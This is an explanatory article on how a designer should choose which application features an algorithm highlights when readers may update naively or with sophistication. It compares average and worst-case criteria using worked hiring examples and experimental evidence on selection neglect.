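# Designing for an average or for the worst case when it is unknown whether people are naive or sophisticated

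## The design problem: one policy for people who read it differently

When people decide long and detailed cases, software often selects what they see. The designer has to fix the selection rule in advance, usually without knowing how users will interpret the selection. Some people take the facts they see at face value, while others also ask why the software chose those facts and left out the rest. A rule that suits one group can serve the other badly, so the designer needs a criterion for choosing a single rule for both. Decision theory offers two standard criteria. The first minimises the average loss across the two groups, and the second minimises the loss of whichever group fares worse.

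Hiring is a typical setting. The University of Michigan's *Resume Screening*, a guidance page for hiring staff, permits AI tools to summarise résumés and highlight how an applicant's experience matches the job description, while people make every selection decision. Suppose such a tool processes a whole application and shows the hiring manager four items from it, none of which mentions a professional licence that would be useful in the job. Two managers who see the same four items may form different beliefs about the applicant. One guesses whether the applicant has a licence based on applicants in general. The other reasons that the tool would have shown a licence if there were one, and concludes that the applicant has none.

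Guo and Spiess (2026) model this situation mathematically in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*. Their algorithm picks out facts already in the file and makes no recommendation. They give two reasons for studying this kind of help. First, a manager can more easily combine private knowledge with individual facts than with a bare recommendation. Second, a fact copied from the file stays true even if the algorithm that chose it is unreliable, whereas nobody can guarantee that a summary written by a language model is true.

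### Features, policy and signal

A case in the model is a list of d features, X = (X₁, …, X_d), such as the entries of an application. Cases follow a probability distribution P. The algorithm sees all of X, but the human can take in at most k features, where k is a fixed limit on attention.

Before any case arrives, the designer commits to a policy σ, a function that assigns to every possible case x a set I = σ(x) of at most k features, possibly none. The human receives the signal (I, X_I), which consists of the names and values of the chosen features. A policy may show the same features in every case, or it may adapt to the case and show, for instance, whatever is most unusual about this applicant.

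### Two ways of updating on the same signal

A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before learning anything about the case at hand, and a posterior is what those probabilities become afterwards. Suppose 30% of applicants hold the licence. A manager who has seen none of the file should put the probability that this applicant holds it at 0.3, which is the prior. If the screen then shows ten years' experience, and half of applicants with that much experience hold the licence, the probability rises to 0.5, which is the posterior.

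Both types of human in the model start from the same correct prior P, and both calculate without error. They differ in what they take themselves to have learned. The naive human (N) updates on the values alone:

P(X | X_I)

This human treats the choice of I as if it had nothing to do with the case, and does not need to know σ. The sophisticated human (S) knows σ and also updates on the fact that it chose this set:

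P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I)

For a deterministic policy σ, it is simple to get from the first formula to the second. The naive human keeps every case that fits the values on the screen. The sophisticated human also removes the cases in which σ would have shown a different set, then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Under a fixed list, no cases are removed and the two posteriors are the same, so the designer's difficulty arises only with policies that adapt to the case.

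Statisticians encountered this problem long before anyone applied it to algorithms. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern distinguish a "naive space", which contains only the possible states of the world, from a "sophisticated space", which also contains what the informant would have said in each state. Updating gives the same answer in both spaces under a condition called coarsening at random, which requires the informant to be equally likely to give the information in every state consistent with it. They show that this condition holds rather rarely.

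Naive updating fails in the Monty Hall puzzle. A contestant picks door 1 out of three, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 and reveals a goat. Naive updating rules out door 3 and gives doors 1 and 2 a probability of 1/2 each. But the host never opens the contestant's door or the door with the car. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he can open door 2 or door 3, and if he picks at random he opens door 3 only half the time. The correct probabilities are therefore 1/3 for door 1 and 2/3 for door 2, so the contestant should switch.

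The smallest example of highlighting has one yes-or-no feature, and Guo and Spiess use it as a building block in one of their proofs. Let X equal 1 if the applicant holds the licence, which happens with probability p, and 0 otherwise. The policy shows the feature only when X = 1. If the licence appears on the screen, both humans know that X = 1. If the screen stays blank, the sophisticated human can infer that X = 0, because the policy would have shown a licence. The naive human still thinks the probability of a licence is p.

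### Action, loss and risk

After updating, each human takes the action with the lowest expected loss under their own posterior. A loss function measures how bad an action is in a given case, and expected loss is the average of this loss over the possible cases, weighted by probability.

In the version of the model that Guo and Spiess use most, the action is an estimate of a target, such as the full list of features, and the loss is the squared distance between the estimate and the truth. The best action is then the posterior mean. If a quantity Y has mean m and variance V under someone's beliefs, the expected squared error of an estimate a is V + (a − m)², which is smallest at a = m.

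Squared loss is convenient, and it is also justified when designers do not know what the estimates will be used for. Suppose a later decision depends on a weighted combination of the estimates, and an adversary can pick any weights whose squares sum to at most one. Guo and Spiess show that the largest squared error the adversary can cause in that combination equals the squared distance between the full set of estimates and the truth.

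The risk of a policy for a given type is that type's expected loss when cases arrive according to the true distribution P:

R^N(σ) = average loss of the naive human under σ

R^S(σ) = average loss of the sophisticated human under σ

The human acts on their beliefs, but how the action turns out on average depends on the true distribution. In the licence example, the sophisticated human always estimates correctly, so R^S = 0. The naive human errs only when the screen is blank, which happens with probability 1 − p. They then estimate p when the truth is 0, so the squared error is p² and R^N = p²(1 − p), which is 0.063 when p = 0.3. A manager with no screen would estimate 0.3 for everybody and have a risk of p(1 − p) = 0.21. Selective display therefore helps the naive human considerably, though less than it helps the sophisticated one.

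With a single feature, the designer could show it every time. The limit k matters when there are more features than the designer can show. Suppose there are two independent features, a licence and a reference from a former employer, each present in 30% of applications, and k = 1. A fixed list that always shows the licence leaves both types guessing about the reference, with a risk of 0.21. An adaptive policy instead shows the licence if the applicant has one, and the reference if the applicant has only that. If both are missing, it shows that the licence is missing.

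The sophisticated human can now work out the whole application in two of the three situations. If the screen shows a reference, there is no licence, and if it shows that the licence is missing, there is no reference. They remain uncertain only when the screen shows a licence, which happens in 30% of cases, so their risk falls to 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063. The naive human estimates 0.3 for whichever feature the screen leaves out. The squared error is 0.09 in the 91% of cases where that feature is absent and 0.49 in the 9% where it is present, so the risk is 0.126. Both types do better than under the fixed list, and the sophisticated human has half the risk of the naive one.

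### The two objectives

The designer has to choose one σ and does not observe which type will read the signal. Let λ be the share of sophisticated people in the population or, for a single unknown reader, the designer's probability that the reader is sophisticated. The weighted average, or Bayesian objective, is to choose σ so as to minimise

λR^S(σ) + (1 − λ)R^N(σ)

In words, the designer minimises the loss of a person drawn at random from the population. The worst-case or minimax objective is to choose σ so as to minimise

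max{R^S(σ), R^N(σ)}

Under the worst-case objective, the designer minimises the risk of whichever type has the higher risk. For the policy with the licence and the reference, the weighted average risk at λ = 0.5 is 0.0945 and the worst-case risk is 0.126. Guo and Spiess propose both objectives, and they note that the worst-case objective reduces to minimising naive risk wherever sophistication never increases risk.

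The worst-case risk is the higher of the two types' risks. Each type's risk is an average over applications, so a policy with a low worst-case risk can still leave a manager badly wrong about an unusual applicant.

λ is a share of people, not a measure of how naive any one person is. Guo and Spiess expect real decision-makers to mix both kinds of reasoning. In the one-feature example, someone who sees the blank screen and settles halfway between the two estimates, at 0.15, has a risk of 0.7 × 0.15², or about 0.016. Under the same policy, a population split evenly between the two types has an average risk of 0.0315, about twice as much.

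### Where the two criteria come from

Both objectives come from statistics, where the unknown is usually a fact about the world, such as the proportion of defective items in a delivery. The statistician Abraham Wald outlined a general theory of such problems in 1939 and connected it to game theory in 1945. *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald 1950) gives the full theory. An experimenter chooses a decision rule, and each rule has a risk that depends on the unknown state. If the experimenter knows a prior distribution over the states, the natural choice is the rule with the lowest average risk, which Wald calls a Bayes solution. But Wald thought that in many problems one could not assume such a distribution exists, and that even where it did, the experimenter usually would not know it. In those situations, he thought it was generally reasonable to use a minimax solution, the rule with the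 lowest maximum risk across all states.

The comparison with games treats Nature as an opponent who picks the state. Wald saw a weakness in this comparison, since Nature can hardly be said to want the experimenter to lose. But because the experimenter does not know Nature's choice, he still found it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if Nature were hostile. How much of the minimax idea Wald owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games is disputed, according to a biography on the University of St Andrews website.

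In the highlighting problem, the unknown state is the human's type, N or S, the policy σ is the decision rule, and λ is the prior. As Majumdar (2023) explains in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, the Bayes criterion assumes that whoever applies it knows the true distribution of the state, while the minimax criterion uses no prior information beyond the list of possible states. A designer who minimises the weighted average therefore needs a roughly correct λ, while one who minimises the worst case does not need λ but cannot benefit from good evidence that nearly everyone is sophisticated.

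### What the basic model assumes

In the basic model, the human sees only the signal. This is a simplification even in hiring, since staff are supposed to verify AI-generated summaries against the original application under the Michigan guidance. The limit k is best read as a limit on how much people will look at in practice. Guo and Spiess consider a human with private information in an extension.

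The designer and the human also want to minimise the same loss. This separates highlighting from most work on persuasion, where a sender chooses what to disclose to influence a receiver. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), for example, the sender can run extra experiments and conceal the results. The receiver's "naive belief" is what the receiver would believe if the sender had disclosed everything. It can differ from the receiver's actual posterior because the receiver may suspect concealment. By contrast, Guo and Spiess's algorithm omits facts for lack of space, or because showing them would lead the human to a worse estimate.

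Both types also know P, the true distribution. Guo and Spiess point out that the definitions still apply to a human with a mistaken prior. The comparison between the two types is then less reliable, because someone who reasons carefully from wrong probabilities can end up further from the truth than someone who reasons less.

The most demanding assumption is that the sophisticated human knows σ exactly, including what it would have shown in cases that did not occur. The Monty Hall puzzle shows why this matters. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and, when the car is there, the host opens door 3 with probability q. After he opens door 3, the probability that the car is behind door 1 is q/(1 + q). This is 1/3 if he picks at random, 1/2 if he always prefers door 3, and zero if he avoids door 3 whenever he can. A contestant who knows that the host selects, but does not know q, cannot calculate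 this probability. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) proposes ways to update when naive updating gives the wrong answer and the selection mechanism is unknown. A hiring manager who suspects that the software favours good news, but does not know its rule, is in the same position and fits neither of the model's two types.

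## Weighting each type by its share of the population

A designer who minimises the weighted average λR^S + (1 − λ)R^N, where λ is the share of sophisticated people, will accept a higher risk for one type if the risk for the other type falls enough. If λ is 0.5, a one-unit fall in R^S offsets a one-unit rise in R^N. If λ is 0.8, it offsets a four-unit rise, because there are four sophisticated people for every naive one.

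### Policies as points on a graph

The trade-off is easiest to see on a graph where each policy is a point, with R^N on the horizontal axis and R^S on the vertical axis. Points further down and to the left are better. Policies that give both types the same risk lie on the diagonal, and those that give sophisticated people a lower risk than naive people lie below it.

In the earlier example with a licence and a reference, the fixed list has risks (0.21, 0.21) for the two types, and the adaptive policy has risks (0.126, 0.063). The adaptive policy has the lower risk for both types, so the designer prefers it at every λ. The choice depends on λ only when neither policy is better for both types.

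Statisticians draw the same picture with possible states of the world in place of types. In lecture notes from KTH (2015), a university in Stockholm, the "risk set" is the set of all points that some decision rule can reach. Its lower boundary consists of the points that no rule can improve on in one state without doing worse in another.

On the graph, all points with the same weighted average lie on a straight line with slope −(1 − λ)/λ. The designer chooses the policy with the lowest weighted average. Its point is the first one reachable by some policy that such a line touches as it slides up and to the right from near the origin, keeping its slope. As λ rises from near zero to near one, the line goes from steep to nearly flat, and the choice shifts from depending mostly on the naive risk to depending mostly on the sophisticated risk.

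The Simon Fraser University lecture notes *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods* apply this method to a commuter who does not know whether it will rain. Cycling has a loss of 0 in sun and 8 in rain, public transport 2 and 5, and driving 5 and 3. A commuter who is 90% sure of sun should cycle, one who thinks sun and rain equally likely should take public transport, and one who is 90% sure of rain should drive. At 60% sun, cycling and public transport both have an average loss of 3.2. The sliding line then lies along the whole edge between their points, and tossing a coin to choose between them also gives an average loss of 3.2.

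A middle option may not have the lowest average cost at any probability. Suppose public transport cost 4.5 in any weather. Cycling would have a lower average cost than public transport whenever the chance of rain was below 56%, and driving would whenever it was above 25%. Public transport would therefore never be the best choice on average, even though its highest cost, 4.5, is below the highest cost of cycling (8) or driving (5). Similarly, a designer who minimises a weighted average will never choose a compromise policy whose point lies above the line between two more extreme ones.

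Economists also use this graph to study fairness between groups. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, give the example of a hospital algorithm that diagnoses 90% of "Blue" patients correctly but only 50% of "Red" patients. They plot each algorithm as a pair of group error rates. In their terms, a utilitarian designer minimises the error rate across the whole population, and a Rawlsian designer minimises the higher of the two groups' error rates. They also allow for designers who dislike the gap itself and might accept more errors for both groups to narrow it, which a designer who minimises a weighted average would never do.

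An algorithm that knows which group a patient belongs to can use a different rule for each group. Liang and colleagues show that the reachable pairs of group errors then form a rectangle, so the designer can lower one group's error without changing the other's. In the highlighting problem, the designer does not observe whether a person is naive or sophisticated, so a single policy determines the risk for both types.

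### Case A: the sophisticated-optimal policy is costly for naive people

Case A is an example from Guo and Spiess with a specific number filled in. It has two features, X₁, which is 0 or 1, and X₂, which is 0 or 9, and the four combinations are equally likely. The screen has room for only one feature. In hiring, X₁ might be a minor certificate worth one point to the employer, and X₂ might be experience worth nine. The human estimates both features, and the loss is the sum of the squared errors.

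If the policy always shows X₂, both types have to guess X₁. They estimate 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in all four states, so their loss is always 0.25. The policy's point is (0.25, 0.25). No policy gives naive people a lower risk, since their loss is 0.25 in any state where the screen shows X₂, 20.25 where it shows X₁, and 20.5 where it shows nothing.

The sophisticated-optimal policy shows X₁ when x₁ + x₂ is odd and X₂ when the sum is even:

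| State (x₁, x₂) | Sum | Screen shows | Naive estimate of the missing feature | Naive loss | Sophisticated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | even | X₂ = 0 | X₁ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | odd | X₁ = 1 | X₂ = 4.5 | 20.25 | 0 |
| (0, 9) | odd | X₁ = 0 | X₂ = 4.5 | 20.25 | 0 |
| (1, 9) | even | X₂ = 9 | X₁ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 10.25 | 0 |

A sophisticated person can always work out the missing feature, because the choice of feature, together with the value shown, reveals the value left out. If the screen shows X₁ = 1, for example, the sum must be odd, so X₂ must be 0. A naive person does not make this inference, and in half of the states sees the minor feature and has to guess the major one. The policy's point is (10.25, 0).

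The weighted average is 0.25 if the designer always shows X₂, and 10.25(1 − λ) under the coded policy. The coded policy is better only when λ exceeds 80/82, or about 0.976. Even if 97% of managers were sophisticated, the designer would do better to always show X₂, because the few naive managers would lose so much under the coded policy.

Other policies do not change this threshold. Each state in which the screen shows something other than X₂ adds at least 5 to R^N. With one such change, for instance showing X₁ only in state (1, 0), the sophisticated risk falls to 0.125 and the naive risk rises to 5.25. These risks are exactly halfway between those of the other two policies, so this policy ties with them at the threshold and is never the only best choice. With two or more changes, R^N is at least 10.25 and R^S cannot fall below zero, so no such policy beats the coded policy.

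If the larger feature takes the values 0 and B, with B odd as in Guo and Spiess's version, the threshold is (B² − 1)/(B² + 1), which is 0.8 for B = 3 and 0.9998 for B = 99. When B = 1, the two features matter equally, the code leaves naive people no worse off, and the threshold is zero. The result in Case A therefore depends heavily on how the designer scales the features. It assumes that an error of half the range in X₂ is 81 times as bad as an error of half the range in X₁.

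### Case B: the sophisticated-optimal policy is cheap for naive people

In another example from Guo and Spiess, both features are 0 or B. Their sophisticated-optimal policy shows X₁ when the features are equal and X₂ when they differ, so a sophisticated person can again recover both features. A naive person has to guess one feature in every state, as under a fixed list, and the two are equally hard to guess. For B = 10, always showing X₁ gives the point (25, 25), and the adaptive policy gives (25, 0).

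With these numbers, a designer certain that everyone is naive would be indifferent between the two policies, even though one is far better for sophisticated people. With any positive λ, the designer would prefer that policy. This illustrates a general result in the SFU notes. If every state has positive weight, a rule that minimises the weighted average cannot be improved on in one state without doing worse in another. The result can fail when a state has zero weight.

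Case B is a variation on this example that removes the tie. X₁ is 0 or 10 and X₂ is 0 or 11, again with four equally likely states and room for one feature. Naive people now do slightly better when the screen shows X₂, since X₁ is then the feature they have to guess and its range is smaller. Always showing X₂ leaves both types estimating X₁ as 5, with a loss of 25 in every state, so its point is (25, 25). The adaptive policy shows X₁ when both features are low or both are high, and X₂ otherwise:

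| State (x₁, x₂) | Features | Screen shows | Naive estimate of the missing feature | Naive loss | Sophisticated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | both low | X₁ = 0 | X₂ = 5.5 | 30.25 | 0 |
| (10, 0) | mixed | X₂ = 0 | X₁ = 5 | 25 | 0 |
| (0, 11) | mixed | X₂ = 11 | X₁ = 5 | 25 | 0 |
| (10, 11) | both high | X₁ = 10 | X₂ = 5.5 | 30.25 | 0 |
| Average | | | | 27.625 | 0 |

The weighted average under the adaptive policy is 27.625(1 − λ), which is below 25 once λ exceeds about 0.095. Even if only one manager in ten is sophisticated, the designer should use the adaptive policy. As in Case A, changing the display in a single state gives a point halfway between the two policies, here (26.3125, 12.5), which leaves the threshold unchanged.

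### The prices of complexity and simplicity

Guo and Spiess have names for what each type loses when the designer optimises for the other. Let σ^N be a naive-optimal policy and σ^S a sophisticated-optimal one. The price of complexity is the extra loss of naive people under the policy designed for sophisticated people:

Δ^N = R^N(σ^S) − R^N(σ^N)

The price of simplicity is the extra loss of sophisticated people under the policy designed for naive people:

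Δ^S = R^S(σ^N) − R^S(σ^S)

Each price is one type's regret under the other type's best policy, so neither can be negative.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive-optimal policy (R^N, R^S) | (0.25, 0.25) | (25, 25) |
| Sophisticated-optimal policy (R^N, R^S) | (10.25, 0) | (27.625, 0) |
| Price of complexity | 10 | 2.625 |
| Price of simplicity | 0.25 | 25 |
| λ at which the designer switches | 0.976 | 0.095 |

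Each price compares one type's risk under two policies. In Case B, the naive-optimal policy gives both types a risk of 25, yet the price of simplicity is 25 because sophisticated people could have had a risk of zero. Guo and Spiess show with their two examples that either price can be arbitrarily large.

The prices also determine the threshold. Switching from σ^N to σ^S saves Δ^S for each sophisticated person and costs Δ^N for each naive one. It lowers the average when λΔ^S is greater than (1 − λ)Δ^N, which means when λ is greater than

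λ* = Δ^N / (Δ^N + Δ^S)

In Case A this is 10/10.25, and in Case B it is 2.625/27.625. The formula applies when no third policy has a point below the line between σ^N and σ^S. If one does, the designer uses at least one intermediate policy as λ rises, much as the commuter switches from cycling to public transport to driving.

A designer who misjudges which side of λ* the true share λ lies on adds |λ − λ*| × (Δ^N + Δ^S) to the average loss. Suppose that in Case A the designer believes 99% of managers are sophisticated and chooses the coded policy, but only 90% are. The average loss is then 1.025, compared with 0.25 from always showing X₂. In Case B, a designer who assumes that everyone is naive when half the managers are sophisticated has an average loss of 25, compared with 13.81 under the adaptive policy. Evidence about λ is most valuable when λ could plausibly lie on either side of λ*, and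 a rough estimate is enough when it clearly lies on one side.

### What happens as the sophisticated share rises

In both cases, raising λ moves the designer to a policy with a lower sophisticated risk R^S and a higher naive risk R^N. More generally, raising λ never moves the designer to a policy with a higher R^S or a lower R^N.

To prove it, take two shares with λ < λ′. Let the designer's choice at λ have risks N and S, and let the choice at λ′ have risks N′ and S′. Each choice is at least as good as the other at its own share:

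λS + (1 − λ)N ≤ λS′ + (1 − λ)N′

λ′S′ + (1 − λ′)N′ ≤ λ′S + (1 − λ′)N

Adding the two inequalities, collecting terms and dividing by λ′ − λ gives

S′ − S ≤ N′ − N

The sophisticated risk cannot have risen, so S′ ≤ S. If S′ were greater than S, then N′ would also be greater than N, and the policy chosen at λ′ would be worse for both types than the one chosen at λ. The designer would not have chosen it.

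Suppose the naive risk had fallen, so that N′ < N. Since S′ ≤ S, the policy chosen at λ′ would also have been better at λ, which contradicts the choice made at λ. So N′ ≥ N. The proof does not depend on the loss function or assume that sophisticated people do better than naive ones.

The chosen policy can change abruptly, as it does in Case A at λ = 0.976, where R^N jumps from 0.25 to 10.25. The minimised average, V(λ), has a kink at each threshold but no jump, because the two policies have the same average there. V stays at 0.25 until λ reaches 0.976 in Case A, and at 25 until λ reaches 0.095 in Case B. In both cases it then falls in a straight line to zero.

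V is also concave, which means that a straight line between any two points on its graph never lies above the graph. To see why, take a share λ that is a mixture of two others, λ = tα + (1 − t)β, with t between 0 and 1. For any fixed policy, the weighted average is a straight line in λ. The best policy at λ therefore has an average there equal to t times its average at α plus 1 − t times its average at β. Those two averages cannot be lower than V(α) and V(β), because V is the minimum at each share. Hence

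V(λ) ≥ tV(α) + (1 − t)V(β)

*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) proves this for decision problems in general, where the weight mixes two probability distributions over outcomes. Grünwald and Dawid call the result well known and credit it to DeGroot (1970).

Concavity means that a designer can only gain from being able to tell populations apart. Suppose a company has two offices of equal size, one with only naive managers and one with only sophisticated managers. In Case B, a designer who knows which office is which can give each its own policy, with risks of 25 and 0, which average 12.5. A designer who has to use one policy for both offices faces λ = 0.5, and the lowest average risk is about 13.81. In Case A, the average risk is 0.125 with separate policies and 0.25 with a single policy.

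### People who are partly naive

So far we have assumed that everyone is either fully naive or fully sophisticated, but economists have a standard way to describe people in between. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) starts from evidence that people infer too little from others' actions, even when those actions reflect private information. One result is the winner's curse. In an auction for something worth the same unknown amount to everyone, the highest bidder has probably overestimated its value, and bidders who overlook this tend to pay too much.

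*Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) defines a partly "cursed" person as someone who acts on a blend of two beliefs. A belief that treats other people's actions as unrelated to the state of the world has weight χ (the Greek letter chi), and the correct belief has weight 1 − χ. People with χ = 0 draw the full inference from others' actions, and people with χ = 1 draw none.

In the highlighting problem, the corresponding person puts weight χ on the naive posterior and 1 − χ on the sophisticated one. Under squared loss the best estimate is the mean of a person's beliefs, so blending the beliefs is the same as blending the estimates. If a^N is the naive estimate and a^S the sophisticated one, the partly naive estimate is

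a^χ = χa^N + (1 − χ)a^S

Cohen and Li find the blend strange as a literal account of how people think, since a person would have to work out the correct belief and then disregard part of it. They prefer to describe partly cursed people as relying too much on their own private information. The designer's calculation only requires the formula to describe people's estimates reasonably well.

The formula for this person's risk is an original derivation from Guo and Spiess's definitions and does not come from the literature. Consider one feature and one signal. Given the signal, the feature's true distribution is the sophisticated posterior, which has mean a^S and some variance v. An estimate a then has an expected squared error of v + (a − a^S)². This equals v for a sophisticated person and v + (a^N − a^S)² for a naive one. The partly naive estimate differs from a^S by χ(a^N − a^S), so its expected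 squared error is v + χ²(a^N − a^S)². Adding up over features and averaging over signals gives

R^χ(σ) = R^S(σ) + χ²[R^N(σ) − R^S(σ)]

A person who is half naive therefore has a quarter of a fully naive person's extra loss, because halving an error divides its square by four. In the earlier example of a blank screen, R^S was 0 and R^N was 0.063, and the person who settled halfway between the two estimates had a risk of about 0.016, which fits the formula.

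If χ varies from person to person, the average risk in the population is

(1 − m)R^S(σ) + mR^N(σ), where m is the mean of χ²

This is the original weighted average with m in place of 1 − λ, so m is the effective naive share. The thresholds in Cases A and B still apply, with λ = 1 − m. If everyone is half naive, m is 0.25, and the designer should act as if 75% of people were sophisticated.

Using the mean of χ in place of m, the mean of χ², can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose average naivety in Case A is 0.1. If one manager in ten is fully naive and the rest are fully sophisticated, m is 0.1. The coded policy then has an average risk of 1.025, and the designer should always show X₂. If every manager is one-tenth naive, m is only 0.01. The coded policy then has an average risk of 0.1025, which is lower than the 0.25 from always showing X₂.

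The mean of χ² equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so the designer needs to know both how naive people are on average and how much they differ. The correction matters little if most people are close to one extreme or the other, as some laboratory experiments have found.

*Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) gives both readings of χ for games in which players move in turn. In its main version, χ measures how much each player neglects the link between what other players do and what they know. In an alternative version, a player responds to the fully cursed belief with probability χ and to the correct belief otherwise. This is equivalent to drawing players from a population in which a share χ is fully cursed. Under squared loss, χ = 0.5 gives an effective naive share of 0.25 on the first reading and 0.5 on the second.

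The formula assumes that each person's χ is the same for every signal. A manager who reasons carefully about a blank screen but takes a full one at face value has no single χ, so the gap between R^N and R^S is not enough to calculate the manager's risk.

The formula also depends on squared loss, where a small shift in belief causes a small shift in the estimate. When people choose between two actions, a shift in belief may either leave their choice unchanged or switch it. For example, in a game in Cohen and Li, the state is good with probability 3/4. An informed player takes part exactly when the state is good, and an uninformed player has to decide whether to enter. The payoff from entering is 1 if the informed player takes part. If the informed player stays away, the payoff from entering is −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad state. The payoff from staying out is 0.

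The informed player stays away only in the bad state, so entering is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2. A fully cursed player treats the absence as uninformative, and so expects a payoff of −2 when the informed player stays away, which is the average of −1 and −5 weighted by the chances of the two states. This player therefore overestimates the value of entering as 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4.

A partly cursed player values entering at −1/2 + (3/4)χ, and so enters only if χ is above 2/3. The effective naive share would be zero if everyone had χ = 0.5, because they would all stay out, and one if everyone had χ = 0.7, because they would all enter.

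## How many people are naive, and how a designer can find out

To minimise the weighted average, a designer needs to know whether λ, the share of sophisticated people, is above or below the threshold λ*. The best evidence comes from economists' experiments on how people interpret selected information. Most use abstract tasks with numbers or coloured urns, so they give only a rough idea of how managers would read a screen of highlighted facts.

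### Silence and selected evidence

Economic theory predicts that people with good news they can prove will disclose it, and that their audience will treat silence as bad news. Suppose sellers know their product's grade, from A to D, and can prove it with a certificate. Sellers with an A will show it. Buyers then infer that a silent seller has at most a B, so sellers with a B gain by showing theirs too, and so on until only sellers with a D stay silent. This process, which economists call unravelling, requires sophisticated buyers. If buyers assume that a silent seller has average quality, sellers with poor grades gain by hiding them.

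Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple game between senders and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders withheld. Senders' expectations of how credulous receivers would be were accurate on average, and those who expected more credulous receivers withheld more.

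A highlighting tool usually shows a few facts out of many, rather than none. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studied this situation with 414 students. An urn is red or yellow with equal probability and contains balls marked A, B, C or D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are As and 10% are Ds, and in the yellow urn these proportions are reversed. The sender sees the urn's colour and N balls drawn from it, and can show the receiver at most K of them. Both know N and K. The receiver then states the probability that the urn is red. Senders earn more when the stated probability is high, and receivers earn more when it is accurate.

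When the sender has only one ball and shows an A, the receiver doesn't need to allow for selection. The probability of a red urn is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the average guess was also 0.82. When the sender can choose one ball out of 50, they nearly always have an A to show, whatever the urn's colour. If every sender showed their best ball, the correct probability would be about 0.50, but the average guess was 0.64.

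It would be wrong to attribute the whole gap between 0.64 and 0.50 to naivety. A minority of senders with yellow urns avoided showing their best balls, apparently because they did not want to deceive anyone, so an A was better evidence than the theory implies. Farina and colleagues therefore calculated the best guess given what the senders actually did. The table compares how far guesses fell when senders had more balls to choose from, for messages of equal quality:

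| Balls the sender can show (K) | Balls available (N) | Actual fall, in percentage points | Best fall | Actual as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 18.7 | 29.2 | 64% |
| 1 | 50 | 17.0 | 25.8 | 66% |
| 3 | 10 | 24.7 | 30.9 | 80% |
| 3 | 50 | 28.2 | 43.1 | 65% |

Receivers thus made about two-thirds of the necessary correction in three treatments and four-fifths in the other. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, interpret these results and those of Jin and colleagues as evidence that people partly allow for selection but are not sceptical enough.

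These averages still do not determine λ, the effective naive share. If receivers make two-thirds of the correction on average, λ is 1/3 when one receiver in three is fully naive and the others are sophisticated, but only 1/9 when every receiver makes two-thirds of the correction.

People may also find some inferences harder than others. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory experiment in which senders could disclose either one or two attributes. With two attributes, senders disclosed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to be suspicious of anyone who revealed one attribute and hid the other. But receivers were no more suspicious than they were with one attribute. A manager who sees a certificate but no licence on the screen has to make this kind of inference.

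### Two types, and many people in between

Data on individuals show more clearly whether people fall into types. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment at the University of Bonn in which participants estimated the average of six numbers. The computer drew each number from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, all equally likely. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers on the side they had guessed, adding others if needed to make at least three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

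In one task, the first number was 150 and the other five were 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50. A participant who guessed "above" saw the 150 and both 110s but not the 90 or the 50. The four visible numbers, including the first, add up to 520. A sophisticated participant knows that both missing numbers are below 100, so they average 70, which gives an estimate of (520 + 140)/6 = 110. Someone who simply averages the visible numbers gets 130. The median answer was 120. In a control group, which saw a 70 in place of each missing number, the median was 110.

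Enke measures neglect with a parameter χ, which is 0 for people who correct fully and 1 for people who average what they see. Its mean was 0.49 among the 74 participants in the main treatment, who each did eight tasks. Enke also estimated χ for each of 224 participants in this treatment and two variants. About a third were approximately rational, and 23% neglected the missing numbers completely. So λ is about 0.33 if a designer counts only the approximately rational people as sophisticated, and about 0.77 if the designer counts everyone except those who neglected the missing numbers completely.

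Both estimates lie between the thresholds for Case B (0.095) and Case A (0.976), so the designer would make the same choices with either one. If a threshold were near 0.5, the choice would depend on how the designer classified the people in between.

Many of those people have no stable type. Only 53% of participants gave at least three answers out of eight that fitted the same value of χ. Of these, 87% were either exactly rational or exactly neglectful, which supports the two-type model for about half the sample. The others corrected for the missing numbers in only some tasks.

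The neglectful participants also differed from the naive human in Guo and Spiess's model, who fills each gap with a sensible guess. In the task above, the naive human would assume the missing numbers average 100 and estimate 120 instead of 130. To test which description fits better, Enke ran a version with 75 people in which the computer chose at random which numbers to leave out. The naive human would make no mistake here, because there is no selection to neglect. Yet the answers split into the same two groups, and many people again averaged only the numbers they saw. These people seem not to have thought of the missing numbers at all. For such people, the naive risk R^N may understate the true loss, and even a fixed list can mislead them.

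### How the task and the screen change people's behaviour

In Enke's experiments, neglect was greater when the arithmetic was harder. In two further treatments, any missing number had to be 70 if the participant had guessed "above", so correcting for it was equally easy in both. One group saw simple numbers, such as four 130s, and the other saw awkward ones, such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. Neglect was 0.2 to 0.3 lower on the χ scale with the simple numbers, and lower by a similar amount when participants averaged two numbers instead of six. Enke's explanation is that arithmetic distracts people from thinking about what they cannot see.

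A complicated display may itself make people more naive, which is a problem for the weighted average because it uses the same λ for every policy. If 80% of managers draw the right inferences from a simple rule but only 50% do so from a complicated one, the designer should evaluate each rule using the share for that rule. An estimate of λ from one display may therefore be too high for another.

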